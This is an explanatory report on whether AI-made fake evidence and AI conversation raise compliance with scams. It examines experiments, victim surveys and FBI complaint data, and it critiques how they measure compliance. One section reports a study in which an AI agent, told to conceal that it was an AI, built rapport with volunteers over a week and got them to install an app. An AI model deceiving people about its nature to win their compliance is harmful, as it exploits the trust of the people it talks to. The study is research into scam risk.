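# Whether AI-Generated Fake Evidence Makes People Comply with Scams More Than Words Alone

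## The question and the comparison that would answer it

A scam is an attempt to trick somebody into handing over money or information. Many scams consist of little more than a false story told by phone or message. Others add fake evidence, such as a letter on official-looking paper, a photograph or a recording. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound and video on request, gives scammers new ways to make this evidence. They can use a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person, or a deepfake, which is AI-made or AI-altered audio or video that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. Finding out whether people who see or hear such evidence pay more often than people who only hear a story, and how much of any difference comes from AI, requires a comparison that is easy to get wrong.

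### One call in four versions

One example is the family emergency scam, in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble, or as a lawyer or police officer acting for that relative, and asks the target to send money immediately and keep it secret. *Examples of Family Emergency Scams*, a consumer guide from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes this pattern and mentions that some scammers add a cloned voice. The story works without AI. The FTC was already warning in 2013 about callers who invented a friend or relative "thrown in jail" abroad.

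Suppose a caller tells a woman that police are holding her grandson and that she must pay his bail within the hour. The call could take four forms:

1. Story only. The caller gives the account and asks for the money.
2. Story plus a claim. The caller adds that a video of the grandson in custody exists, but sends nothing.
3. Story plus a conventional forgery. The caller sends a video that somebody made with ordinary editing software, say by cutting old footage of the grandson into footage of a police station.
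4. Story plus an AI forgery. The caller sends a video of the same scene that a generative model produced.

The arrest is the pretext, the false story that gives the target a reason to comply. The video is fabricated evidence, meaning a forged voice, image, document or video offered as proof of the pretext. It is claimed evidence if the caller only mentions it, in which case it need not exist, and shown evidence if the grandmother watches it.

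Criminals do show victims fake evidence in this way. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025) describes people who claim to have kidnapped a relative, demand a ransom and then send an altered photo or video as "proof of life". The notice says the media come from social media and other public sites, but it does not specify that AI was used to alter them, so some of these cases may be conventional forgeries.

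Definitions of "scam" vary slightly. The Federal Reserve's *ScamClassifier Model and Definitions*, a payments-industry work group's scheme for sorting cases, defines a scam as "the use of deception or manipulation intended to achieve financial gain" and lists fake arrests among its examples. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024), a study with Ontario's securities regulator, separates scams, in which the target willingly hands something over, from frauds, which take money or data without the target's knowledge or consent. That distinction matters for fabricated evidence because a forged video can only sway someone who is deciding whether to hand something over.

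Australian law's definition of a scam, as quoted in the Parliament of Australia's *Provisions of the bill*, covers an attempt "whether or not successful", so an attempt that everybody ignores still counts. The enacted text in the Federal Register of Legislation (2025) names several forms of deception, including impersonation of a regulated business, none of which requires a forged item.

Scam compliance, then, is a separate thing from the scam: it means doing what the scammer asks, whether that is paying, investing, disclosing information or installing something. The compliance rate is the share of targets who do it. This follows the ordinary usage in social psychology, where Cialdini and Goldstein (2004), in *Social Influence*, define compliance as acquiescence to a request. (Some psychologists use the word more narrowly. For Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, people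 comply when they give in to win a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. A grandmother who pays because she believes the story would not count. In the broad sense she does, and so does one who doubts the story and pays anyway.)

### The added effect

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers randomly assign people to the four calls and count how many pay. The rates below are invented to show the arithmetic.

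| Version of the call | Compliance rate (invented) |
|---|---|
| Story only | 20% |
| Story plus claimed video | 24% |
| Story plus conventional forgery | 30% |
| Story plus AI forgery | 31% |

The added effect of fabricated evidence is the compliance rate with the pretext and shown evidence, minus the rate with the same pretext alone. Writing "none", "claimed" and "shown" for the rates:

added effect = shown − none

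For the AI video that gives 31 − 20 = 11 percentage points. Adding and subtracting the rate for the claimed video splits the figure in two:

shown − none = (claimed − none) + (shown − claimed)

In the invented numbers, 4 of the 11 points come from the grandmother believing that proof exists, and a scammer can get those with a one-sentence claim to have it. The other 7 come from her watching the video. If most of the added effect in real scams came from the claim, better tools for making video would matter much less than people fear.

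Either part could also be negative. A claim of proof might make a target wonder why the caller needs it. Showing the proof gives the target something to check, so a bad enough forgery could persuade fewer people than no forgery. The FBI notes that fake kidnapping photos often miss a tattoo or a scar, or get the body's proportions wrong, and that some senders use timed messages to limit how long the target can inspect them.

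None of this isolates AI. The 11 points are the effect of having a video at all, and a conventional forger would have got 10 of them. The effect of AI itself is a further difference:

effect of AI = AI-made − conventionally forged

which is 31 − 30 = 1 point. A newspaper could report the 11 and a sceptic the 1, both from the same table and both correctly.

Few studies make the full comparison between no evidence, claimed evidence and shown evidence. *Innocent But Proven Guilty* (Nash and Wade, 2008) comes close to one part of it. Students were falsely accused of taking play money during a gambling task. All of them were told that a video proved it, and half were shown a doctored clip. The researchers made the clip between two sessions on the same day, using conventional editing software to replace a green tick on the student's screen with a red cross. The experiment measures how much showing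 the fake video adds to claiming that it exists. It cannot measure the effect of the claim itself because, as Nash and Wade acknowledge, no students were accused without any mention of evidence.

Sample size is another obstacle, especially for the question about AI. By the usual standard (a 5% significance threshold and a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference), researchers would need roughly 240 people per version to detect a rise in compliance from 20% to 31%, and about 33,000 per version to detect a rise from 30% to 31%. If an experiment of ordinary size finds no difference between AI and conventional forgeries, it therefore rules out only a large difference.

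The unit needs care too. If compliance goes from 10% to 15%, it has risen by 5 percentage points, and also by 50% in relative terms, because 5 is half of 10. A rise from 40% to 45% is again 5 points but only 12.5%. Percentage points convert directly into people (5 more victims for every 100 targets), while a relative change means little without the starting rate. The Behavioural Insights Team give their main result both ways: participants put 9 percentage points more of their money, or 22% more, into AI-enhanced scams than into conventional ones. Together the two figures imply a starting share of about 41%. (One line of the report has 2% in place of 22%, which must be a slip.)

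### When the story changes along with the evidence

The grandmother hears the same story in all four calls. If the caller with the AI video also had a better script, the video and the script would be confounded, meaning we couldn't tell from the results which of them had made more people pay.

In the Behavioural Insights Team experiment, about 2,000 Canadians divided a simulated $10,000 among six investment posts, three legitimate and three fraudulent. The researchers made an AI-enhanced version of each fraudulent post, changing each in a different way. They used an AI tool to correct and sharpen the wording of one, turned another into a pitch for AI-driven trading, and gave the third, a cryptocurrency offer, a polished AI-generated video with a testimonial from a supposed industry expert. They then compared the total invested in the three AI-enhanced scams with the total invested in the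 three conventional ones.

Only the video resembles fabricated evidence. The trading algorithm is a new pretext, and the corrected grammar only improves the wording of the old one. Any of these changes could account for most of the 9 points. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the groups of people alike but not the materials they see. The design is reasonable for a regulator who wants to know whether scammers gain from AI tools as a package, but it can't isolate the added effect of a forged video.

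A video of a frightened young man in a cell serves as evidence, but it also gives the grandmother more details of the story and upsets her. A fair test of theevidence's effect would have the caller who only claims to have a video describe what it shows, so that both groups of targets know the same facts. It would still be hard to make both groups equally afraid.

### Belief, intention and action

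Ideally, researchers would measure whether the grandmother pays. They seldom can, because they cannot actually scam people, so they measure one of four other things, which can be roughly ranked by how close they come to a real payment.

Internalization means coming to believe a false claim rather than merely going along with it, and it can diverge completely from compliance. In the second of Nash and Wade's two experiments, 14 of the 15 students who saw the doctored video signed a confession, as did 14 of the 15 who were only told about it. Yet 11 of those who saw the video fully believed they had taken the money, compared with 2 of those who were only told. Showing the video had a very large effect on belief but none on signing, though with nearly everyone signing there was hardly any room for one. In an early study of schoolchildren, Kelman found that the group under the most pressure to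 endorse a message about comic books conformed most in their essays, while the group with more freedom changed their attitudes most.

Skill at spotting fakes is an even less direct measure of whether people pay. In *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, Ashraf (2026) cites a pooled estimate that people detect deepfakes about 55.5% of the time, barely better than guessing, and concludes partly from this that defences based on perception have "already failed". But a detection rate doesn't show how often people comply, because a grandmother who cannot tell that a video is fake may still ring her grandson to check, and one who suspects a fake may pay in case it is real.

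The next measure is stated intention, where people read a scam and report what they would do. *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation* used this measure in an experiment with a fraudulent prize letter, and the researchers could not verify whether anyone would have phoned to claim the prize. Intentions are generally a poor guide to behaviour. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, a vaccination study from Hong Kong, cites a review of 47 experiments in which medium-to-large changes in intention produced only small-to-medium changes in behaviour. According to *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one's future self reduces the intention-behavior gap*, roughly half of people who intend to take up a health-related behaviour do not follow through.

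Those figures mostly concern things people meant to do but put off. With scams, people may well underestimate how likely they are to comply, since hardly anyone filling in a questionnaire at leisure expects to panic on the phone. Either way, we can't calculate how many people would pay from how many say they would.

Behaviour in a laboratory is real, but the stakes are artificial. Nash and Wade's students gave up a £6 fee by signing. The Canadian investors had to invest all of their $10,000 in play money, so they did not have the option of doing nothing, which is what most targets of real scams do. They did earn a little extra if their choices performed well. The 41% share of play money placed in fraudulent posts therefore does not mean that 41% of people would fall for them.

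The strongest measure of compliance is what people do in the field. In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, researchers posing as a fictitious government agency contacted older adults about a supposed breach of their retirement benefits. Of those contacted, 16.4% engaged without scepticism, and nearly three-quarters of that group gave personal information. Another 15.1% engaged warily and gave nothing. The result is therefore 31.5%, 16.4% or about 12%, depending on whether one counts any engagement, trusting engagement or disclosure. Only disclosure is compliance with the scam, and even that is not a payment. Such experiments are scarce, probably because ethical rules make them difficult. Cialdini and Goldstein suggest this reason in the related field of obedience to authority, where few researchers both run an experiment and measure behaviour.

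### Cheaper forgery and more persuasive forgery

Forged letters, badges and websites are older than generative AI. The Behavioural Insights Team lists fraudulent websites and testimonials as standard tools of boiler rooms, makeshift offices from which scammers sell worthless investments. In 2008, Nash and Wade already described desktop video editing as simple and popular. Ashraf argues that AI has "industrialized" an ancient crime, but this is mainly a claim about scale. It could be true even if an AI forgery persuades no better than a good conventional one.

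Under the invented rates, how many more people pay because of AI video depends heavily on what scammers would have done without it. Suppose scammers make 1,000 calls, and AI makes a fake video quick enough to produce that they include one every time. If they would otherwise have relied on the story alone, because forging a video took too long, the number of people who pay rises from 200 to 310. If they would have sent a conventional forgery anyway, it rises from 300 to 310. Experiments on targets can't reveal what the scammers would have done.

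## How often people comply when a scam offers little but a story

In the invented table, 20% of the grandmothers paid when given only the story. Researchers have estimated the real rate indirectly. Some sent older adults messages from a made-up government agency. Others asked people how they would respond to a fraudulent prize letter, or had a stranger chat with volunteers for a week and then ask for a favour. Their estimates range from about 5% to nearly half, and much of that variation comes from differences in what they counted as compliance and whom they studied.

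### An agency that did not exist

The fake-agency experiment already mentioned, *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, comes closest to a real scam. The Rush Alzheimer's Disease Center in Chicago ran it with the investor education foundation of FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms. The researchers invented a "US Retirement Protection Task Force" and, in the last three months of 2021, contacted 644 participants in a long-running Rush study of ageing in its name. The participants were nearly 86 years old on average and had an average of 16 years of education. More than three-quarters were women, and 92% were White. They had not consented to this experiment, but an ethics board approved the deception on condition that the researchers explained it afterwards.

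Each participant got a letter in early October and another in early November. The letters claimed that the agency had tried several times to reach them about a possible breach of their account, and told them to confirm their details through a toll-free number or a website. The 223 participants with an email address on file got the same message by email. A live agent also tried to phone every participant twice, told those who answered about suspicious activity on their account, and asked whether a requested change to the account was legitimate.

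Of the 644 participants, 441 (68.5%) neither answered the phone nor called the number. Another 97 (15.1%) were wary: they questioned the caller's intentions, asked what the task force was or refused to cooperate. The researchers call the remaining 106 (16.4%) the "conversion" group. This loose category includes people who gave the last four digits of their Social Security number, people who only confirmed that they had not changed their name or address, and people who talked to the agent without voicing any doubt. Close to 5% of all participants gave the Social Security digits, which are probably what an identity thief would want most.

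Many of the 68.5% didn't pick up the phone, and some may never have read the letter, so they did not necessarily resist the story. Of the 203 people who spoke to the agent, 52% converted, roughly 38% shared personal information and around 15% gave the digits. A scammer deciding whether the calls are worth making cares about the 12% of all participants who disclosed something. The 38% is more useful for judging whether evidence makes a story more persuasive, because it counts only people who heard the story.

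Seventeen participants called the toll-free number themselves, and 12 of them (71%) converted, compared with 94 of the 186 (51%) who answered a call from the agent. The researchers had sent the official-looking letter to both groups, so the difference doesn't show that the letter made people comply. The callers had also selected themselves by opening the letter, taking it seriously and dialling the number. People who threw the letter away as a scam were not counted among the callers, but they were counted in the other group if they answered the agent's call. Of the 644 people on the mailing list, 12 (just under 2%) converted by calling in. With only 17 callers, the 20-point gap could easily be due to chance, as a rough 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to +43 points.

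The experiment doesn't quite measure the effect of a story alone, either. The letter and the website were themselves forgeries, though simple ones that needed no AI, and no group of participants got the phone call without the letter, so we can't tell how much the letter added. The researchers could easily have tested this by posting the letter to a random half of the participants, which would have given them a good chance of detecting an increase in disclosure of about 8 percentage points (from 12% to 20%, say). We can learn little from the website, because it recorded 246 visits but could identify only the 20 participants who typed in a code from the letter or email.

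The researchers think their rates are lower than those of real scams. Real scammers impersonate real agencies and apply pressure that this agent did not, and their targets are often less educated than this group. Those are good reasons to expect higher rates among other people in their eighties, but they are much weaker evidence about people of 40.

### Changing the words of a prize letter

Experiments with prize letters can show which parts of a story make people comply, which the Rush experiment can't do because it used one story throughout. These letters are common in mass-marketing fraud, in which scammers send the same offer to thousands of people. The letter says that the reader has won a large sum and must call an "activation number" to claim it. The call costs little and commits the reader to nothing, but scammers learn from it who is worth pursuing, and they ask for fees later.

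Wood, Liu and colleagues, in *Call to Claim your Prize* (2018), modelled a prize letter on 25 real ones from a postal inspector in Los Angeles and showed it to 211 American adults, recruited online and paid 50 cents each. They wrote four versions, varying authority and scarcity. To vary authority, they had the sender claim to have got the reader's name either from Target, Costco and Walmart or just from "our vendor". Scarcity, in persuasion research, means that an offer is limited in number or time. To vary it, they either set a firm deadline or asked the reader to claim the prize as soon as possible, so this comparison also tests urgency.

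Wood and colleagues had expected 5–10% of readers to show interest, but 49% said they were at least somewhat likely to call. The version of the letter made no detectable difference, though with about 105 people on each side of a comparison, the experiment could reliably pick up only a large effect, of about 19 percentage points. After adjusting for everything else they had measured, the researchers found that people whose letter had a deadline but no famous shops were less willing to call than people whose letter had both. This hints that authority matters, but the result is hard to interpret because the adjustments included how risky and how beneficial each reader found the offer, and the wording of the letter could have influenced those opinions.

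In a second experiment, with 291 people, every letter had the famous shops and the deadline, and the researchers varied the cost of claiming the prize. On a scale from 1 to 7, average willingness to call was 3.19 with no fee, 2.48 with a $5 fee and 2.39 with a $100 fee. Charging a fee made people less willing to call, but raising it from $5 to $100 made little further difference. Across all three groups, 26% were at least somewhat likely to respond. Wood and colleagues attribute the fall from 49% to the fees. The drop of 0.7 to 0.8 points within the second experiment is better evidence of the fees' effect, because the 49% came from a different sample and about a third of the second sample faced no fee.

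The findings so far concern what people said they would do. In *Why do individuals respond to fraudulent scam communications and lose money?*, Fischer, Lea and Evans (2013) measured actual replies by mailing letters to members of the public. According to Wood and colleagues, appeals to authority and scarcity were common in real scam material and in interviews, but neither authority nor the size of the reward reliably changed how many people replied to the letters.

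Scammers may keep using techniques that had little effect in these experiments because the experiments tested weak versions of them. That seems more likely to me than scammers simply copying each other's letters. A line about Walmart carries far less authority than a caller who claims to be a police officer, and a deadline weeks away is not very urgent. Wood and colleagues make a similar point, and suggest trying a named tax authority or a 24-hour limit. A letter also gives the reader time to think, which a live call does not (a later section covers scripted voice calls). The Rush agent did claim government authority, but to every participant, so there is no comparison group to show whether the claim mattered. On this evidence, mild appeals to authority and urgency do little in writing, and the effect of strong ones is unknown.

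### Willing and suspicious at once

*Compliance with mass marketing solicitation* reused the letter with famous shops, a deadline and no fee, and offered a prize of $500,000. This time all 701 participants read the same letter, but their instructions differed. Half had to concentrate on its exact details, and the other half had to imagine summing it up for friends or family in a sentence or two. The instructions were based on fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store both the precise wording of a message and its gist. According to the theory, someone who focuses on the gist ("this could be a trap") should be less tempted than someone who weighs a precise sum of money against a vague risk.

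Overall, 43% of people were willing to call. The instructions had no reliable effect, with average willingness at 3.78 out of 7 in the group told to focus on details and 3.51 in the group told to focus on gist. Both sets of instructions may have made people more careful than usual, but the study could not test this because it had no group without instructions.

Yet 75% of the participants judged the letter to be a scam. Since 43% said they would call the number and only 25% thought the letter was genuine, at least 18% of the whole sample said they would call and also judged the letter to be a scam. They make up at least four in ten of those willing to call. The overlap may have been smaller when people decided whether to call, because the researchers asked whether the letter was genuine only after other questions, including some about the participants' own history with fraud. Those questions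 could well have raised new suspicions.

In the first experiment in *Call to Claim your Prize*, 61% of readers mentioned that the letter might be a scam, but 49% were willing to call. People may reason that a free phone call is worth making for a chance at half a million dollars. Modic and Lea's *Scam Compliance and the Psychology of Persuasion* (2013) mentions earlier interviews in which some victims described a doubtful offer as a kind of gamble.

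Fabricated evidence is supposed to work by making the pretext more believable, so it helps a scammer less when the target is willing to respond to a story they already doubt. It might win over people who refuse because they suspect a scam. They made up at least 32% of this sample, since 57% were unwilling to call and at most 25% of the sample could have been unwilling while thinking the letter genuine. In principle, then, fabricated evidence could have changed many people's minds.

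In all these experiments, the best predictors of willingness were how beneficial and how risky people thought the offer was. Among the 701 participants, the benefit rating alone accounted for about half of the variation in willingness. Wood (2024), summarizing this line of research, reports that perceived benefits and risks also drove responses in a later experiment with five types of letter. *Susceptibility to COVID-19 Scams* adds perceived genuineness as a predictor. These correlations are less informative than they look, because someone who has just said they would call about a prize is unlikely to rate the offer as worthless, and the two answers may be little more than the same opinion given twice. Of the things researchers deliberately varied, only the fee changed willingness.

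### Which targets comply

Both *Call to Claim your Prize* and the 701-person experiment wrongly cite Modic and Lea for a response rate of 58%. Modic and Lea gave students descriptions of 14 scams, openly labelled as scams, and asked whether *people* were likely to respond favourably to each one; 58% of the students said yes for at least one. They worded the question indirectly because they expected respondents to deny their own gullibility, but the answers are still opinions about what others would do.

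The students' own histories are more useful. At some point, 30% had given personal information to someone running one of the schemes and 33% had lost money, mostly to "free gift" offers and online auctions. In a second survey, 74 of 429 internet users said they had responded to at least one of nine such offers in the past three years, and 19 had lost money. These rates cover years and many encounters, so they don't show how often a single attempt succeeds.

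The second survey also asked about personality. People who admitted to poor self-control were much more likely to have responded to a scam, as were people who said their friends easily influenced them. Each additional point on the scale of trust in authority went with roughly half the odds of having responded, although Modic and Lea's discussion treats deference to authority as another cause of compliance. All of these estimates are weak evidence, because the analysis used eight predictors and included only 27 people who had responded. The finding on self-control is a little firmer, since low self-control also predicted losing money in the student survey.

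In the Rush experiment, the conversion group differed most clearly from the other participants in scam awareness, scoring about a third of a point worse on a seven-point scale. They also answered fewer financial questions correctly than the people who had talked to the agent warily (73% against 80%), though this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out participants with dementia. Loneliness, trust in others, depression, income, education and past victimization did not reliably distinguish the groups. In the conversion group, 6.7% said they had been defrauded before, compared with 12.6% of the wary group, a difference that could be due to chance.

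Results on age conflict. In *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age*, Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024) secretly sent 182 adults aged 18 to 90 two simulated phishing emails a day for 30 days. Phishing messages try to trick the reader into clicking a link or entering information. Susceptibility rose with age. Poor working memory increased susceptibility further, but only among older people who carried APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. In the prize-letter experiment with fees, older participants were if anything less willing to call.

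The participants may be part of the explanation. Those in the letter experiments came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Their average age was in the late thirties, and the older ones were probably comfortable using the internet. The measures also differ, because Pehlivanoglu and colleagues counted opening an email towards susceptibility, along with clicking its link and submitting information, and opening an email isn't complying with a scam. Their participants were also tested in a laboratory on telling phishing emails from safe ones. The correlation between test scores and behaviour at home had a magnitude of only 0.21, so skill at spotting fakes explained about 4% of the differences in how people acted.

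Education is just as inconsistent a predictor. Less educated people were more willing to respond in both experiments by Wood and colleagues and in the second survey by Modic and Lea, but not among the 701 readers of the $500,000 letter. A history of responding did stand out in that group. Of the 369 people who had received a similar offer in real life, the 50 who had replied were noticeably more willing to call this time too.

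### A week of conversation, then a request

A scammer who sends a letter has one chance to persuade, but in romance-baiting the scammer spends weeks or months building affection or friendship by text before steering the target to a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) staged a one-week version of this and compared an AI system with human partners.

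The researchers told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online and that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a member of staff with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent running mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and instructed to hide that it was an AI. It split its messages into short bursts, made occasional typos, waited before replying and restarted the conversation when it lapsed. Both partners followed a plan for the week adapted from real scam playbooks. They could send only text, not photos or voice notes, and could not make calls, so neither could show the volunteers any evidence of who they were. In that respect, this is a purer test of words alone than the Rush experiment.

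On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The share who installed it was 46% for the AI agent and 18% for the human. Volunteers also trusted the AI more, rating it 3.78 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.31 for the human, according to Greenberg (2026) in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, a report for WIRED.

Of the 32 people who enrolled, 10 dropped out, so the percentages are based on only 22 people, about 10 of whom complied with the AI and 4 with the human. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but report neither a confidence interval nor a test for it. Calculated from those counts, the 95% intervals are roughly 27–65% for the AI and 7–39% for the human. Because every volunteer received both requests, whether the difference is significant depends on how many people agreed to both. It passes the usual 5% threshold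 only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. If the dropouts count as refusals, the rates fall to about 31% and 13%. The statistical evidence for a difference in trust is stronger (p = 0.007), but it comes from the same 22 people.

The two requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the AI agent asked for help with a productivity app that it claimed to have worked on and had been mentioning since the fifth day. Greenberg reports that the researchers used different requests because identical ones would have made the volunteers suspicious. That is sensible, but it means the AI had a better pretext as well as, perhaps, a better manner. Many people would do a small favour for a friend's project but ignore a tip about a game.

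A third problem with both rates is that the partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, and the volunteers had agreed to spend a week talking to them. A request from someone connected with a university study to try a free app is very different from a stranger's request to invest one's savings. Some biases run in the opposite direction, because real scammers have months of practice and much more time with each target, and the researchers suspect that their human partners were less effective than professionals. Anthropic told Greenberg that the model is no longer available and that newer versions have stronger safeguards against fraud. Newer models might be more pleasant to talk to, or more likely to refuse to take part in a scam.

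Despite these faults, the experiment raises the possibility that AI increases scam compliance through conversation alone. If so, a test of fabricated evidence that compared an AI scammer who sends fake photos with a human scammer who sends none could not separate the effect of the photos from that of the conversation, which could be larger.

### What the rates imply for fabricated evidence

| Experiment | What counted as compliance | Rate |
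|---|---|---|
| Fictitious agency, everyone contacted | Giving Social Security digits | about 5% |
| Fictitious agency, everyone contacted | Sharing any personal information | about 12% |
| Fictitious agency, those who spoke to the agent | Sharing any personal information | about 38% |
| Prize letter, no fee (211 people) | Saying they would probably call | 49% |
| Prize letter, no fee (701 people) | Saying they would probably call | 43% |
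| Prize letter, with fees for most readers | Saying they would probably respond | 26% |
| Week of chat with a human | Installing an app | 18% |
| Week of chat with an AI agent | Installing an app | 46% |

None of these people paid a scammer, so the table has no baseline for payment. For smaller steps, between one in eight and one in two people seem to comply with a story that has little or no proof behind it. The field figure of 38% is the best single estimate, but it comes from people in their eighties, and a forged letter came with the story. A request for money lowers the rate, while low awareness of scams and poor self-control probably raise it.

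A baseline this high limits how much compliance can be attributed to fake evidence. Suppose a forged document raised disclosure from 38% to 50% among people who hear the story. That increase of 12 percentage points would be large, but of every 50 people who saw the document and complied, 38 would have complied without it. Many of those 38 might later remember the document as what convinced them.

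## What victims say persuaded them, and what complaint records show

One way to study whether fake evidence works is to ask people who lost money what convinced them. They can describe real payments to criminals, which an experiment cannot ethically reproduce. But people who kept their money may have seen the same things, so victims' answers mean little unless they are compared with the answers of people who didn't pay.

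### Victims and people who got away

DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2019) made such a comparison in *Exposed to Scams*, a report for the FINRA Foundation, the Better Business Bureau (BBB, a network of North American consumer organizations) and the Stanford Center on Longevity. In August 2018 they emailed more than 90,000 people who had reported a scam on the BBB's Scam Tracker website. Fewer than 1.6% of them (1,408 people) gave usable answers. Their average age was 56, two-thirds were women and 73% had a degree. Of the respondents, 47% had not engaged with the scammer, 30% had engaged but lost nothing, and 23% had lost money.

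Losses depended heavily on the type of scam. Of those who reported an online purchase scam, 47% had lost money, compared with 3% of those who reported a fake tax demand. Where the scam began on social media, 91% had engaged and 53% had lost money, compared with 39% and 11% for phone calls. The social media figures probably leave out most of the people who resisted, because somebody who scrolls past a fraudulent advert may never realize what it was and has nothing to report, while somebody who hangs up on a fake tax inspector knows that a scammer called and may report it. The difference in losses therefore doesn't mean that social media scams are five times as persuasive.

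The researchers asked everyone who had engaged to rate a list of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Those who lost money agreed more strongly that the scammer seemed official, that they were under time pressure, that they felt intimidated and that they worried about missing an opportunity. All these differences were statistically significant. None of the statements mentioned a document, picture or recording. The closest to a question about fabricated evidence was "They seemed official", but a scammer can seem official by naming a tax authority or sounding like a bureaucrat, as well as by sending a forged letter. Hindsight may also explain some of the gap, because people who paid have a reason to remember the scammer as convincing, and people who stopped are more likely to remember the flaws.

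Suspicion seems to have stopped more people than checking did. Among those who engaged but lost nothing, 71% said they had felt that something was not right, while 26% had researched the offer and 16% had looked into the scammer's background. If such unease protects people, a good forgery might help a scammer by easing that feeling. But the researchers asked this question only of people who had kept their money, so we don't know how many victims felt the same unease and paid anyway. At least one respondent had suspected a scam very early and ignored the feeling.

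People who had already heard of the particular scam were also less likely to lose money; 9% did, compared with 34% of those who had not heard of it.

People were more likely to lose money if they had nobody to discuss the offer with or chose not to discuss it. Victims were also slightly lonelier, averaging 4.5 on a scale from 3 to 9, compared with 4.0 for everyone else. Isolation may make people easier to deceive, but scammers also order their targets to keep quiet, and losing money could make someone feel alone. In the fake-agency experiment, loneliness did not reliably predict who complied.

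A fifth of those who engaged said an organization, such as a bank, had tried to stop them. Of this group, 51% avoided losing money, a result DeLiema and colleagues call promising. But 57% of everyone who engaged avoided losing money, so people who got a warning did no better than the rest. Bank tellers and shop cashiers usually step in when someone is about to pay, so they meet people the scammer has already persuaded. Their warnings may stop many of these people from paying, but the survey can't show how many would have paid without one.

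### Does deference to authority matter?

Before the survey, the researchers interviewed a small number of people about their encounters with scammers. The FINRA Foundation's *Exposed To Scams* (2021) describes 17 of these interviews. According to CBS News, the researchers found that people who lost money were less likely to question authority. One woman paid $500 to a man who claimed to be from the IRS because, she said, "you don't want to mess with the IRS".

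*Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2025), a later study with the same main title, tested this idea on 3,087 Americans, 19% of whom said they had lost money to a scam in the past year. Attitudes to authority were not related to victimization, but two other beliefs were. Among the quarter of respondents who most strongly saw wealth as a zero-sum game, 25% had lost money, compared with 14% of the quarter who saw it that way least. People who thought the world unfair also reported more losses, though being scammed may well have led them to think so.

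The 2025 survey compared victims with everyone else, including people no scammer had approached. A belief could therefore be correlated with victimization either because it makes people comply or because people who hold it encounter more scams. This makes the 2025 design weaker than the 2019 one for studying fabricated evidence, even though its sample is larger and more representative.

The two BBB sources differ on age. In the 2019 survey, people who lost money were on average two or three years younger than those who never engaged. In the BBB Institute for Marketplace Trust's *2025 BBB Scam Tracker Risk Report Findings Older Adults* (2026), people aged 65 and over had the highest "susceptibility" of any age group, meaning the share of people reporting a scam who had lost money. Older people may have become easier to deceive, but they may also have stopped reporting the scams they ignored.

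### Complaints that mention AI

The public can report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) was the first to count complaints related to AI. These 22,364 complaints made up 2.2% of the total and involved losses of $893 million. That is 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in losses from all complaints, which include hacking and other crimes besides scams. If all the AI-related losses came from fraud, they would be about 5% of the $17.7 billion in losses that the FBI classes as cyber-enabled fraud.

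| Type of complaint | All losses | Losses where the complaint mentions AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |

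In business email compromise, criminals pose as a manager or supplier to redirect a company's payments. Investment scams account for 71% of the AI-related losses. *Understanding Scam Trends and Rail Paths from Reddit Self-Disclosure Narratives* (2026) found a similar but weaker concentration on Reddit, where about 37% of AI-related scam posts concerned investments. The family emergency call with a cloned voice is probably the best-known AI scam, but victims reported losing just over $5 million to such "distress" scams, about 0.6% of the AI-related losses.

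The "AI Related" label is loose. A complaint gets it if the "information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence". This covers a victim who watched a deepfake of a celebrity, but also one who only suspects that a chatbot wrote the messages. Read literally, it also covers someone who lost money to a scheme that promised profits from AI trading, whether or not the scammer used AI. The label misses victims who never realized that AI was involved. The table by crime type accounts for only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints, so we don't know the type of crime for about two in five.

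The FBI thinks the AI label misses a great deal because many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved. It argues that the gap between $632 million in AI-labeled investment losses and more than $8 billion in total investment losses demonstrates this. The FBI may well be right about victims, but the gap can't demonstrate it, because the gap would be the same if victims recognized AI every time and most investment scammers didn't use it.

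Others who repeat the figure tend to leave out its loose definition. The Senate Aging Committee (2026), for example, describes the $893 million as "tied to AI-enabled scams", which is a stronger claim than saying that the complaints mention AI.

Average losses don't consistently suggest that AI makes scams more effective. Investment complaints that mention AI report an average loss of about $145,000, compared with $117,000 for those that don't. In romance and confidence scams, complaints that mention AI report a lower average loss, roughly $30,000 compared with $40,000. Neither difference establishes AI's effect, because people who lose more may investigate harder and write longer complaints, and so be more likely to mention AI.

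FTC data add little on this point. *Robocalls* (2026), a study of spam calls, cites FTC figures showing that people lost $1.1 billion to phone fraud in 2025, with a median loss of $1,835, the highest for any contact method. The FTC sorts these figures by how the scammer reached the victim, so they don't separate calls that used a cloned voice from those that used an ordinary one. According to the Senate committee, losses reported to the FTC's complaint network by people aged 60 and over rose from about $600 million in 2020 to $2.4 billion in 2024, but these totals cover every kind of fraud.

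### A twentyfold increase

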